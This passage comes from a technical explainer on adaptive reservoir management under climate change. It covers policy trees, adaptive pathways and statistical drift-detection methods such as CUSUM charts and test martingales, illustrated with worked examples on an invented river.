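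Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Adaptive operation policies for reservoir management in a changing world* (2023), compared neural-network policies adapted to each decade with fixed policies for a proposed reservoir in Australia's Northern Territory. The adapted policies generally led to smaller water shortages and broke storage limits less, especially in drier futures with rising demand. Their results also varied less between futures, which would make it easier to time a later investment such as enlarging the dam. However, the policies adapted to the 2030s released more water, which greatly reduced shortages but broke the storage limits slightly more often.

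These policies appear to have been trained on the projected conditions of each decade, so the study is good evidence that different decades call for different rules. But an agency learning from its own gauges would adapt later and less accurately.

### Policies written as trees

An agency may prefer to write changes of behaviour into the rule from the start. It can do this with a policy tree like those Brodeur and colleagues trained for Folsom Reservoir, in which each yes-or-no question compares an indicator with a threshold. Herman and Giuliani (2018), in *Policy tree optimization for threshold-based water resources management over multiple timescales*, developed a method for finding such trees and tried it on the same reservoir. Some of their indicators described the reservoir's current state, while others tracked longer-term shifts in climate.

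The search, called genetic programming, is an evolutionary algorithm that recombines and alters whole trees. It selects the questions and the thresholds together. Herman's *Policy Tree Optimization* uses three indicators in the worked example that accompanies the software: storage, day of the year and inflow. The possible actions are to meet demand, make one of five cuts in deliveries, or release water for flood control.

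Here is a small tree for the invented river, in million cubic metres:

- Has inflow averaged less than 950 a year over the last 20 years?
  - **Yes:** deliver 800 this year.
  - **No:** does the lake hold less than 400 at the start of the year?
    - **Yes:** deliver 750.
    - **No:** deliver the full 900.

The lower branch is the rationing policy from the stress test. In the six-year sequence with a mean of 900 and variability up 25 per cent, if the 20-year average stays below 950, the tree delivers 800 every year. That is 89 per cent of the promised amount, the same as in the worst year under perfect foresight. Rationing alone delivered 83 per cent in its worst year. Over the six years, the tree delivers 150 million less than rationing alone but leaves 100 million more in the lake.

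That result overstates how well the tree performs, because 800 a year is exactly what a full lake and those three dry years can supply. The threshold of 950 can also give false signals. On an unchanged river with a mean of 1,000, a 20-year average falls below 950 about 23 per cent of the time, and the agency would then cut deliveries unnecessarily. If the mean starts falling by 5 a year, the average should drop below 950 after about 20 years, when the true mean is already 900. Lowering the threshold to 900 would reduce the false signals to about 7 per cent but delay the response by another ten years.

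In *Policy tree optimization for adaptive management of water resources systems*, Herman and Giuliani (2017) found that policy trees at Folsom outperformed policies from dynamic programming, which works backwards in time to find the best action for each possible state of the reservoir. This result is for one reservoir, and dynamic programming's results depend partly on how finely it divides storage and flow into steps.

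In *Dynamic Adaptation of Water Resources Systems Under Uncertainty*, Cohen and Herman (2021) let the search choose from a wider range of adaptations for northern California, including new infrastructure as well as changes in operation. They then compared policies that stayed robust in held-back scenarios with those that didn't. The two groups selected similar actions but differed mainly in their indicators, particularly the statistics calculated from them, which determine how quickly a policy reacts and how often it reacts wrongly. An agency reviewing a proposed tree should therefore spend at least as much time on what the tree measures, and over how many years, as on the actions it triggers.

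### Planning the next step before it is needed

Retraining a policy can't increase the water supply, so some triggers need to lead to actions outside the operating policy. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning these actions in advance. An adaptation tipping point is the condition under which an action no longer meets its objectives. The time when this happens is the action's "sell-by date", which depends on how the future unfolds. Planners work out the tipping points of each action and map the routes from one action to the next. They then choose signposts, which are the quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values of those quantities that start the next action.

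In Haasnoot and colleagues' example map, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Of the four alternatives, Action B lasts only about another five years before planners must switch again. Action C lasts the whole century in all but one scenario, and Actions A and D last the century in every scenario. Planners may still prefer a less durable route after comparing costs and side effects on a scorecard. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to water management in the Rhine delta, and accept that such an application offers only initial evidence that the method works. Watching a single plan over time proves little without another plan to compare it with.

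On the invented river, every operating policy reaches its tipping point when mean inflow drops below the promised 900 million. That takes twenty years if the mean falls by 5 million a year, and ten years if it falls by 10 million. Suppose a second source of water takes eight years to build. On the slower decline, construction would have to start in year 12, when the mean is still 940 million. By then the 20-year average inflow would have dropped only to about 980 million, and it is below that level nearly 40 per cent of the time even on an unchanged river.

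So the inflow average alone can't justify such a large investment early enough. It could reasonably trigger cheap preparations, such as design work and permits, while the agency gathers other evidence. A change in the operating rule can wait longer because it takes effect quickly. Herman and colleagues point out that operational changes usually cost less than infrastructure and that agencies can reverse them.

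### An outer policy that triggers re-optimisation

Sunkara, Herman and Giuliani combined thresholds with re-optimisation in a study of Lake Oroville published in January 2026. An inner policy controls the reservoir, and an outer policy tracks a set of indicators. When the indicators cross its thresholds, the outer policy triggers re-optimisation of the inner policy on recent observations, rather than following a fixed calendar as in the earlier work. They split the climate projections into training and test sets.

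Politecnico di Milano's *New publication on adaptive reservoir management under climate change* reports that adaptive strategies matched or outperformed historical operations and stayed robust across a wide range of futures. The most important indicators for triggering updates were demand, flood cost and mean annual flow.

Demand is an especially useful item on that list because an agency that monitored only inflow would miss changes in it. Mean annual flow changes slowly, so it is subject to the delays already described. Flood cost needs the most care because, if an agency measures it from recent damage, one large flood could trigger a re-optimisation even though the river hasn't changed.

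Simulations of eight reservoirs in the Sacramento-San Joaquin basin support that caution. In *Detection Time for Nonstationary Reservoir System Performance*, Chen and Herman (2024) kept the operating rules fixed and found that lasting changes in supply reliability were far more likely to become detectable this century than changes in flooding, which natural variability often hid. Some systems may also have no simple trigger. At Lake Ontario, Semmendinger and Steinschneider found that a workable hydrological indicator was harder to identify when decisions and objectives interacted in more complex ways.

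The Oroville result is encouraging, particularly because of the separate test set. But historical operations are fairly easy to beat on a changing river. An adaptive strategy could beat them simply because it trained on better data, so an agency also needs to compare it with a fixed policy trained on the same projections. Only the difference in performance between the adaptive strategy and that fixed policy measures the value of updating. If they perform equally well, the fixed policy is the better choice because it's easier to check.

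Testing two layers also takes much more computing. If the outer policy triggers five updates in each fifty-year scenario, a test on 200 scenarios requires 1,000 re-optimisations. At least some test runs should use the real fitting program rather than a quick approximation, because the search can fail or be left incomplete in service.

### Continuous learning

A policy can also keep learning without separate updates, as the controller for the Danish sea gates does. A reservoir controller would learn the important lessons slowly, because although it may receive a new observation every hour, it gets data from only one wet season a year and perhaps one severe drought in several decades.

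Learning continuously doesn't avoid the choice between speed and accuracy. Suppose a program revises its estimate m of mean inflow after each year's inflow Q:

m(new) = m(old) + α [Q − m(old)]

With α at 0.1, a year 300 million cubic metres above the estimate raises the estimate by 30 million. On the river with declining flow, the typical error settles at about 85 million cubic metres, the same as for a 20-year window refitted every year. With a larger α, the estimate follows the decline more closely but also changes more in response to individual years.

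A more controlled version keeps the rule fixed and updates only its estimate of which future is unfolding. Wang's *Direct Policy Search for Adaptive Management of Flood Risk* applies this idea to policy search, improving decisions with what is learned over time about that future. For the invented river, the agency could update its probability of decline each year, use it as an indicator in the tree, and test the rule at every probability from 0 to 100 per cent before deployment. With a neural network whose thousands of parameters keep changing, nobody can list all the policies it might become. The agency would have to simulate the learning algorithm over many decades, including long wet periods that might erase what the network had learned about drought, and set firm limits on releases that learning can't change.

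### The case against updating

The most serious objection to an updating policy is that it may respond to noise. If the agency refits every ten years on only the latest ten years, the difference between successive estimates of the river's mean flow will have a standard deviation of 134 million cubic metres, even if the river hasn't changed. Refitting every five years on the latest twenty reduces that to 47 million, but the policy will still keep changing when the river hasn't.

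Herman and colleagues suggest testing this directly by generating some scenarios with real trends and others in which strong persistence produces false ones, then checking whether the policy adapts too much or too little. Every test set for an updating policy should include false trends, because a set that contains only drying rivers will always favour quick updates. Natural swings lasting decades can make a real change hard to recognise, so Herman and colleagues recommend solutions that are either robust or reversible. An operating rule can usually be changed back, but past decisions to release or withhold water under a mistaken update can't be undone.

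Frequent updates can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. After a damaging flood, investigators can compare the operators' releases with a published rule. If the policy had changed three weeks before, they would also need the previous version, the data behind the change and the name of whoever approved it. Readable policies make such reviews easier. Politecnico di Milano's *California reservoirs* presents trees as easy for decision-makers to interpret and compare with past rules. That advantage shrinks as a tree grows, and a refitted tree may contain quite different questions from the one it replaces. Accountability is less of a problem when updates come at set intervals, because the agency can publish and explain each version before it takes effect. The problem also doesn't justify leaving a rule unchanged for 66 years, as happened at Lake Mendocino.

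Updates also make it harder for water users to plan. A farmer deciding whether to plant an orchard needs some idea of deliveries over the next twenty years, and may prefer a steady 800 million cubic metres to an amount that changes with every refit. The agency could limit how much deliveries change at each update. A limit of 25 million cubic metres every five years would just keep pace with a river falling by 5 million a year. If the river fell by 15 million a year, the cuts would fall short by another 50 million at each update. The agency would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and users would have to know about it in advance.

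These objections favour a fixed rule when it can meet the agency's limits until the next review, which for the invented river is in ten years. In the stress test, the rationing policy withstood a larger drop in the mean than a decline of 5 a year would bring by then, even with variability up by a quarter. If it also passes full tests with many sequences, the agency has little to gain from updating it sooner. The agency should still set triggers for an early review, mainly for changes outside the tested range, such as a jump in demand or a much faster decline.

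## Monitoring for slow change in operation

A trigger for an early review needs an indicator that responds to changes in the river, the catchment or demand. Most indicators also fluctuate for temporary reasons, so the agency has to choose ones that show a lasting change early and decide how much evidence to require before starting a review.

### Causes, inputs, model errors and results

Climate change affects a reservoir in stages. Winters warm, less snow builds up, inflow shrinks or comes earlier, and eventually there are more shortages or spills. An agency can monitor any of these stages, as well as how far its models' predictions are drifting from observed river flow.

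| Layer | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Temperature, snowpack | Poor guide to how much water the reservoir will lose |
| Inputs | Annual inflow, date by which half of it has arrived, users' demand | Large swings from year to year |
| Model errors | Forecast or simulated inflow minus measured inflow | No response to a fall in rain that the model handles correctly |
| Results | Shortages, spills, very low storage | Rare, and softened by the policy |

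Slow change is usually easiest to detect in temperature. Suppose that annual temperature near the invented river varies by 0.5°C around a warming trend of 0.03°C a year. A test would need about 27 years of data to detect the warming, by the formula given earlier, against 64 to detect a fall in inflow of 5 million cubic metres a year. But the agency can't tell from a degree of warming whether it will lose 5 per cent of its water or 15.

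Each year, the agency can track model errors by repeating its earlier check of the simulator against recent weather. The simulator accounts for most of the difference between wet and dry years, so if rainfall again explains three-quarters of the variance in inflow, the standard deviation of the errors will be about half that of inflow. A long run of errors in which simulated inflow exceeds measured inflow suggests that the catchment is yielding less water from the same rain, as in Victoria, or that the gauge has begun to read low. If the policy relies on weather forecasts, the agency should track forecast errors too, because it used past ones to set its safety margin.

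Results are the last thing to show a change, partly because failures are rare. If the yearly chance of failure doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance of ten years without a failure falls only from 82 to 66 per cent. An agency that initially gave this doubling a 50 per cent chance would still give it a 45 per cent chance after ten years without a failure.

### How a good policy hides a drying river

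Engineers design a policy to protect deliveries when inflow varies, so a good policy delays bad results for longer. On the invented river, the agency has a margin of about 100 million cubic metres, which spills in an average year. If mean inflow falls to 950 million cubic metres, the average spill drops to about 50 million. Users may notice nothing, although the agency has lost half its margin.

A policy that updates can make a shortfall harder to detect, because its delivery target can change. The policy tree described earlier cuts deliveries to 800 million when the 20-year average inflow is low. If the agency compared deliveries with that target, it would record no shortfall. It should compare them with the 900 million it promised, and also track how often the policy rations water, how full the lake is before each dry season and how far the parameters move at each re-optimisation.

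The agency can also keep a frozen copy of the policy it first approved and run it in the simulator every year on the measured inflows. Later updates can't affect this copy's shortages, so the agency can compare them with those in the approval tests, which include hundreds of simulated sequences for an unchanged river. If the frozen copy does worse over ten years than it did in 95 per cent of those sequences, the river has probably changed, even if the updated policy has done well.

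### Choosing indicators

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, studied what to monitor for the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water. They distinguish "environment signposts", which track outside conditions such as sea level, from "performance signposts", which track whether the plan still meets its objectives. Environment signposts often show change earlier because fewer other things affect them, but the people who have to act may find performance signposts more convincing. They say a good indicator is measurable, timely, reliable and convincing, and fits the way the responsible bodies make decisions.

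Haasnoot and colleagues also report when some indicators would reveal a trend if the climate followed a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. In half of the simulated series, the yearly maximum precipitation deficit, a drought measure, showed a significant trend between about 2025 and 2035. For average summer river flow, this happened between about 2035 and 2045. Changes in extreme floods are hard to detect in time, so they suggest using summer flow as one warning of these too, because the scenarios combine lower summer flows with higher winter peaks. This warning is reliable only to the extent that the projected link between summer flows and winter peaks holds.

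Defining a signal to include more frequent events can also reveal change sooner. The Dutch list includes alarms for closing storm-surge barriers as well as actual closures, because alarms are more frequent. A reservoir agency could similarly count the days when storage is below a warning level instead of waiting for shortages.

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, break an indicator's value into relevance and observability. Relevance is how closely the quantity follows whatever determines the policy's success, and observability is how well an analyst can estimate it from the data. The 100-year flood is highly relevant to a levee, but a few decades of data give only a rough estimate of it. They also want the set of indicators to cover every uncertainty that could make the policy fail, with as few indicators as possible. One indicator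 can cover two causes of failure if the agency would respond to both in the same way.

Raso and colleagues tried this on the Niger River at Niamey, Niger. They supposed that an adaptive flood policy had begun in 1985 and replayed the measured flows up to 2013. The levees could hold 2,000 cubic metres per second, and the policy called for raising them if floods would overtop them more than once in 25 years. The two indicators were the 15-year average of yearly peak flows and the highest peak in 25 years. The average began rising in 1997 and passed its highest trigger value in 2012. The 25-year maximum stayed below all its trigger values until 2010, then exceeded them with reasonable confidence in 2012. Raso and colleagues treat the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation. Even though the change at Niamey was fairly rapid, they found no clear-cut signal.

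Herman and colleagues list how to select indicators among the field's open research questions. A program can also learn indicators and triggers together with the policy, as in *A Tree-Based Policy Search Framework for Dynamic Adaptation to Climate Change* (2019).

### Adding up the shortfalls

Repeating an ordinary trend test every year produces too many false alarms, just as testing several quantities at once does. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a test designed for a 10 per cent false alarm rate. Used once, the test kept to that rate, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the rate soon exceeded 10 per cent. Dividing the 10 per cent among all the repeated tests keeps the overall rate within the limit but makes real changes harder to detect.

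Sequential tests allow for repeated checking from the start. The best known is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. To watch for falling inflow, the analyst first converts each year's inflow Q into a shortfall measured in standard deviations. For the invented river this is

z(t) = [1,000 − Q(t)] / 300

The analyst then updates a running total C:

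C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The chart gives an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the total down in ordinary years, so only a sustained shortfall can raise it. Resetting negative totals to zero keeps a run of wet years from cancelling evidence of a later decline. According to Bourazas's university course *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best k is half the shift the analyst most wants to detect. For a fall of half a standard deviation, or 150 million cubic metres a year, k should therefore be 0.25.

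The table gives an example of a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 4, applied to nine years of invented data. The last column is for a second test, explained below.

| Year | Inflow (million cubic metres) | Shortfall z | CUSUM | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1,120 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 640 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 820 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1,060 | −0.2 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
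| 6 | 580 | 1.4 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 700 | 1.0 | 2.75 | 2.79 |
| 8 | 910 | 0.3 | 2.80 | 2.86 |
| 9 | 490 | 1.7 | 4.25 | 5.90 |

The alarm comes in year 9. The last zero was in year 2, so the chart's estimate of when the change began is year 3.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average time to a false alarm:

years to false alarm ≈ [exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

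For k = 0.25 and h = 4, the average time between false alarms is about 77 years. Replacing k in the formula with k minus the size of the fall gives the average detection delay, which is about 13 years for a sudden fall of half a standard deviation and about 27 years for a fall half that size. *XCHART Statement*, a software documentation page, gives almost the same figures from more exact calculations.

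Even with an average of 77 years between false alarms, the chance of one within the first thirty years is about 30 per cent. A different chart could not do much better with the same data. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that, when k is half the shift, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects that shift sooner. The figures assume that the agency knows the old mean exactly. If the true mean was always 39 million below the estimate, which is one standard error for a sixty-year record, false alarms would occur about every 42 years.

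### When the fall is gradual

Most of this theory concerns sudden changes. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* points out that control chart research has concentrated on sudden changes even though drifts are common in industry.

If the invented river's mean falls by 5 million cubic metres a year, the average shortfall doesn't reach the allowance until year 15, and until then C tends to fall back towards zero. The calculated average delay before the same chart raises an alarm is about 23 years, by which time the mean has dropped by about 115 million cubic metres. In roughly one case in ten, the alarm takes more than 36 years.

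An alarm is also fairly weak evidence of such a slow decline. Within twenty years, the chart gives an alarm in about 40 per cent of cases when the river is falling and 18 per cent when it is unchanged. If the agency had thought the two equally likely, an alarm in that period should raise its probability of decline from 50 to about 70 per cent.

Gradual change also makes it harder to estimate when the change began. In an example in *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), two conventional methods each detected a single change late and placed it near the middle of the transition. Data from early in a drift still look much like the old data, which biases any estimate of the new conditions towards the old ones.

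### Betting against "no change"

A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm. A test martingale limits the chance of ever giving one. In its betting form, someone starts with one dollar and bets each year that the river has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. Fair bets have no expected profit, so a large gain is evidence of change. If the river has not changed, the chance that the dollar ever grows to c dollars is at most 1/c, by a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville. An agency that raises an alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks.

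For a suspected fall of half a standard deviation, each year multiplies the money by

exp(0.5 z(t) − 0.125)

On an unchanged river this factor averages exactly 1. After the fall, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.125 a year on average. The alarm level is 20 dollars, and the logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the bet needs roughly 24 years to reach it. That is eleven years longer than the CUSUM needs, but the bet gives a much stronger guarantee. In the nine-year table, the money has reached only 5.90 dollars when the CUSUM gives its alarm.

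The two tests add up the same evidence. Each year the CUSUM adds z − 0.25, and the logarithm of the bettor's money changes by half that amount. But the bettor's losses in ordinary years accumulate, whereas the CUSUM never falls below zero. If the river stays unchanged for twenty years before the fall, the dollar will typically shrink to about eight cents, and the delay after the fall will grow from 24 years to about 44. If the river instead declined steadily by 5 million a year from the start, the bettor would take about 46 years to detect it, or about 40 if they knew the rate of decline and raised the stakes each year to match.

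The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids the penalty for quiet years by starting a new bet at every time step and adding up the bets' values, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. If the alarm is raised when the sum reaches c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps, so with annual data a threshold of 77 gives an average of at least 77 years. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) compared the procedure with the CUSUM on data with persistence. The CUSUM did better at every setting tried, though its advantage was usually smaller when persistence was strong.

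### Conformal martingales

The bets above assume that inflows are normally distributed. A conformal martingale uses ranks instead. The analyst gives each new observation a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error, and finds the share of scores so far that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, this share, called a conformal p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After a harmful change, low values become more common. The analyst can bet on that by multiplying the money by 1.5 − p after each observation, where p is the p-value. The multiplier is 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9.

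This is slow with annual data. The money can grow by at most half each year, so one dollar takes at least eight years to reach 20, even after a catastrophic change. If inflow fell by half a standard deviation, this simple bet would take a little over thirty years.

Persistence is a more basic problem. A standard conformal martingale tests whether observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Observations from an unchanged river with long wet and dry spells aren't exchangeable either, so an alarm might reflect only a natural dry spell.

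*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a version that adapts to mild changes. It reweights the old data to resemble the new mix of inputs and gives an alarm only if the model's errors still look abnormal. A second martingale tracks the inputs alone. If both give alarms, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data. If only the main martingale does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. For a runoff model, the first case is input drift and the second is response drift.

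On three data sets, Prinster and colleagues detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Yearly inflow provides only one observation a year, so these methods are better suited to daily forecast errors. Persistence still needs to be removed first, because the theory requires that the order of earlier observations not affect the next one.

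Adapting to mild changes also carries a risk for a reservoir. A runoff model may predict runoff accurately in a drier climate, so a monitor of its errors would not raise an alarm even as the reservoir runs out of water. The agency needs a separate indicator for inflow.

### Watching for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas took a different approach that ignores harmless changes. Before deployment, they use held-back data to calculate an upper limit for a model's average loss. After deployment, they keep updating a lower limit for the average loss so far, using bounds that remain valid however often they check. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the earlier upper limit by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The method requires a bounded loss, which for a reservoir could be the share of promised water that an agency fails to deliver, since this always lies between 0 and 1.

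The test remains valid if conditions keep drifting. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share of one class of data from 25 to 85 per cent, by ten points every 200 observations, and the test consistently detected the harm. But the test averages the loss over the whole time since deployment. If the loss grows steadily, the average increase is only about half the current increase, so the alarm will be late.

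*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also builds on this running average, with quick detection as an added aim. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows. Slow drift causes almost no harm at first, so its beginning is the hardest part to detect. Measures of harm also belong to the results layer, so a good policy can keep the drift from showing in them, as described earlier.

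### References that drift with the river

Many drift detectors in machine learning compare recent data with slightly older data. This works for sudden changes, but when a river's flow declines slowly, the older data already includes most of the decline, so the difference between the two stays small.

Suppose an analyst compares the invented river's latest ten years with the ten before them. If mean inflow falls by 5 million cubic metres a year, the expected difference is 50 million whether the decline has lasted twenty years or sixty. The standard error of the difference is 134 million, so a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level has a power of only about 10 per cent. If the analyst instead compares the latest ten years with the original sixty-year record, the expected difference after forty years of decline is about 178 million and the power rises to about 53 per cent.

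ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a widely used detector, partly avoids this problem. It extends its window of data until two parts of the window have clearly different averages, then discards the older part. During a slow decline, the window can grow long enough to reveal the change. But each time ADWIN discards old data, it lowers the baseline for later years, so a long decline may look like a series of small, unrelated changes.

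The remedy is to keep one fixed reference, the years used to approve the original policy. After re-optimising the policy, the agency can start a new chart, but it should also keep the old one running. Otherwise it may approve five small adjustments without noticing that the river's flow has fallen by a fifth.

### Setting the alarm from its costs

The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the trade-off between false alarms and delay the field's central problem. SAS, the statistical software company, describes how to choose k and h from the desired average times to an alarm, error probabilities, or costs. Costs seem the best guide for an agency, since they are what it cares about. According to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024), a major difficulty with this approach is calculating the average times, but Siegmund's approximation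 is good enough here.

The expected cost for each real change is roughly

F × (years between real changes) / (years between false alarms) + D × (detection delay)

F is the cost of a false alarm and D is the cost of each year of delay. Suppose a lasting fall of half a standard deviation occurs about once in fifty years and D is $1 million. The table compares F = $2 million with F = $10 million, for k = 0.25.

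| Limit h | Years between false alarms | Delay in years | Total cost if F is $2 million | Total cost if F is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 27 | 8 | $12 million | $26 million |
| 4 | 77 | 13 | $15 million | $20 million |
| 6 | 251 | 21 | $21 million | $23 million |
| 8 | 738 | 29 | $29 million | $29 million |

The lowest limit is best when false alarms do little harm, and h = 4 is best when they do a lot. An agency can reduce the harm by using the first alarm only to start a review of the data. It could use h = 2.5 for that review and h = 6 for an expensive change of policy. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly suggest treating a result with a significance level below 5 per cent as a strong signal, one between 5 and 15 per cent as moderate, and one up to 25 per cent as weak but possibly enough to justify research or preparation.

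The least certain figure in this calculation is the fifty years between real changes, which nobody can estimate well from one river. The agency should repeat the calculation with 20 and 100 years to see whether the best limit changes. For a gradual decline, D should also grow over time, because an outdated policy does less harm in the first years than later.

### Seasons, persistence and several indicators

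Monthly monitoring has to allow for the seasons, or every dry season will look like a decline. The analyst should compare each March, for example, with past Marches, using the mean and standard deviation for March. The chart's alarm limit also needs resetting, because a chart that gives a false alarm every 77 observations would give one about every six and a half years with monthly data. For a river that depends on snow, the agency can also chart the share of flow that arrives between April and July.

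Persistence makes false alarms more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give one every 200 observations gives one every 38 if φ is 0.5. The usual remedy, which is much like prewhitening, is to run the CUSUM on the errors in predicting each year's inflow from the last. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection, because after the first year the prediction already includes part of the fall. On the invented river with φ at 0.3, the delay in detecting a sudden fall of 150 million rises from 13 years to about 18 at the same false-alarm rate. With long-term persistence, this correction only partly solves the problem.

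Each extra chart also adds false alarms. A chart that tests for both rises and falls gives a false alarm about every 38 years, compared with every 77 for a chart that tests for only one. Five independent one-directional charts would together give one about every 15 years. Raising the limit on all five would restore the overall rate to one in 77 years, but it would lengthen each chart's detection delay from 13 years to about 24.

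Related indicators can also make one piece of evidence look like several. For example, snowpack, spring inflow and summer storage may all be low after the same dry winter. Raso and colleagues warn that such redundant indicators can give a false sense of confirmation. The Delta Programme dealt with a long list of indicators by separating those it needed for decisions from those that only help analysts understand a signal.

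The invented agency could set formal alarms on only two quantities, annual inflow and the runoff model's error, and use the others it monitors to investigate. If each chart gives a false alarm every 154 years, the pair gives one about every 77 years. The inflow chart would then take about 18 years to detect a sudden loss of 150 million cubic metres a year. If the loss occurred because the catchment was yielding less water from the same rain, the model-error chart would detect it in about 7 years.

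## Responding to an alarm

In the nine-year example, the CUSUM chart gives its alarm at the end of year 9. Suppose the agency has been using the rationing policy, which cuts deliveries from 900 to 750 million cubic metres when the lake is low. The lake is now down to 30 million cubic metres, out of a capacity of 500 million. The agency has to find out what has happened without running out of water.

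### Checking the measurements

The agency should first check the gauge against the mass balance, which provides a second estimate of inflow. In year 9 the lake fell by 260 million cubic metres while the agency released 750 million, so about 490 million must have flowed in, which matches the gauge. This check isn't independent at a plant like Baba, where engineers already calculate inflow from storage and outflow. It can also mislead if sediment has built up since the last survey of the lake bed.

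The analyst can also plot the river's cumulative flow against that of a neighbouring river. A regional drought lowers both, so the line stays roughly straight. If the line bends, something has changed at one gauge or in one catchment, and the bend gives an approximate date to compare with maintenance records. A few direct flow measurements will show whether the rating curve is still right. The analyst should also check the policy's data feed, because a missing reading stored as zero or a new version of the forecasting system can cause an alarm when the river hasn't changed.

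Even if the measurements are sound, the alarm may be due to chance. The low years that set off an alarm also exaggerate the change. Inflow in years 3 to 9 averaged 743 million, 257 million below the old mean. But whatever the true change, this chart can give an alarm seven years after its last zero only if those seven years average at least 246 million below the old mean. An agency that retrained its policy on those years alone would probably prepare for too dry a river.

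### Finding what has changed

The agency's other measurements help to identify the kind of drift, and so what to correct before retraining.

| What the agency finds | Likely explanation | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low rain or snow, accurate runoff model | Drift in inputs, or a natural dry spell | The weather used for training |
| Runoff model overestimates inflow | Drift in the catchment's response | The runoff model |
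| Normal annual inflow, arriving earlier | Less snow or earlier melt | The seasonal pattern of inflow |
| Normal inflow, more shortages | Higher demand, or operators departing from the policy | The demand curve, or how operators apply the policy |

Suppose the runoff model, run on the measured rain of years 3 to 9, gives an average inflow of 930 million cubic metres a year. Low rain then accounts for 70 million of the shortfall, and the other 187 million is model error. Part of that error is chance rather than lost runoff, because rain explains three-quarters of the variance in inflow, so about a quarter of a chance shortfall would appear as model error even if the river hadn't changed. After allowing for this, and assuming that rainfall hasn't changed permanently, the catchment is yielding about 160 million less a year, with a standard error of about 65 million. The river's present mean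 is therefore about 840 million, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 710 to 960 million.

The agency can now repeat the comparison of its policy with the current rule and perfect foresight, using scenarios from across that range. At 960 million, the existing policy may still be good enough, but at 840 million no policy can deliver the promised 900 million. The evidence favours the second diagnosis but is too uncertain to justify building a new source of water. Five more years of data would reduce the standard error to about 47 million, and design work and permitting can start in the meantime.

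Leaving the policy unchanged makes sense only if it would stay within its limits until the next review and the lake holds enough water to cover a mistake. With 30 million in the lake, the agency needs a fallback rule at once, before it finishes the diagnosis.

### A fallback rule

The table gives the chance that the agency can't deliver a planned amount in year 10, with 30 million in the lake and an annual standard deviation of 300 million.

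| Planned delivery (million cubic metres) | Chance of falling short if the mean is 1,000 | Chance of falling short if the mean is 840 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 33% | 54% |
| 750 | 18% | 35% |
| 600 | 8% | 18% |
| 450 | 3% | 8% |

Delivering 600 million cubic metres instead of 750 million roughly halves the risk in both cases. If the alarm is false, users will have lost 150 million for one year, and most of that water will probably still be in the lake. The agency could return to normal rationing once storage passes 400 million. It should also set a separate trigger for low storage. If it had delivered the full 900 million whenever possible, the lake would have been empty by the end of year 6, three years before the inflow alarm.

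Operators should be able to apply a fallback rule by hand, and the rule shouldn't depend on anything suspected of causing the alarm. If forecast errors caused it, for example, operators could return to the old rule curve. A fallback that saves water for users leaves less room to store a flood, so a reservoir used for both water supply and flood control needs a fallback for each kind of alarm. The agency should test all of them before an alarm occurs.

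The rules for Lake Powell, one of the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, include a fallback of this kind. Water managers normally aim to release at least 8.23 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Under the Department of the Interior's *Operating Guidelines* (2026), they start from a release of 7.0 million acre-feet if the August projection puts the lake below 3,540 feet on 1 October. If even that release would take the lake below 3,510 feet, they hold water back over the winter and choose a total between 6.0 and 7.0 million in April, when they have better information because they can measure most of the winter's snow.

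The 3,510-foot target is 20 feet above the level at which water can leave only through the dam's river outlets, which engineers are reluctant to rely on for long periods. However, the projections use a median inflow forecast. If the forecasts are too high because the river is drying, the fallback will start late.

### Retraining as a choice of data

If the agency retrains the policy after an alarm, it has to decide how much of the old record to keep. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in million cubic metres, of several estimates of the river's present mean. In the last column, the mean dropped by 150 million cubic metres thirteen years ago, which is how long this chart takes on average to detect such a drop.

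| Data used | River unchanged | River falling by 5 a year | Sudden drop 13 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 years | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| Last 20 years | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Last 30 years | 55 | 91 | 101 |
| Last 60 years | 39 | 152 | 124 |
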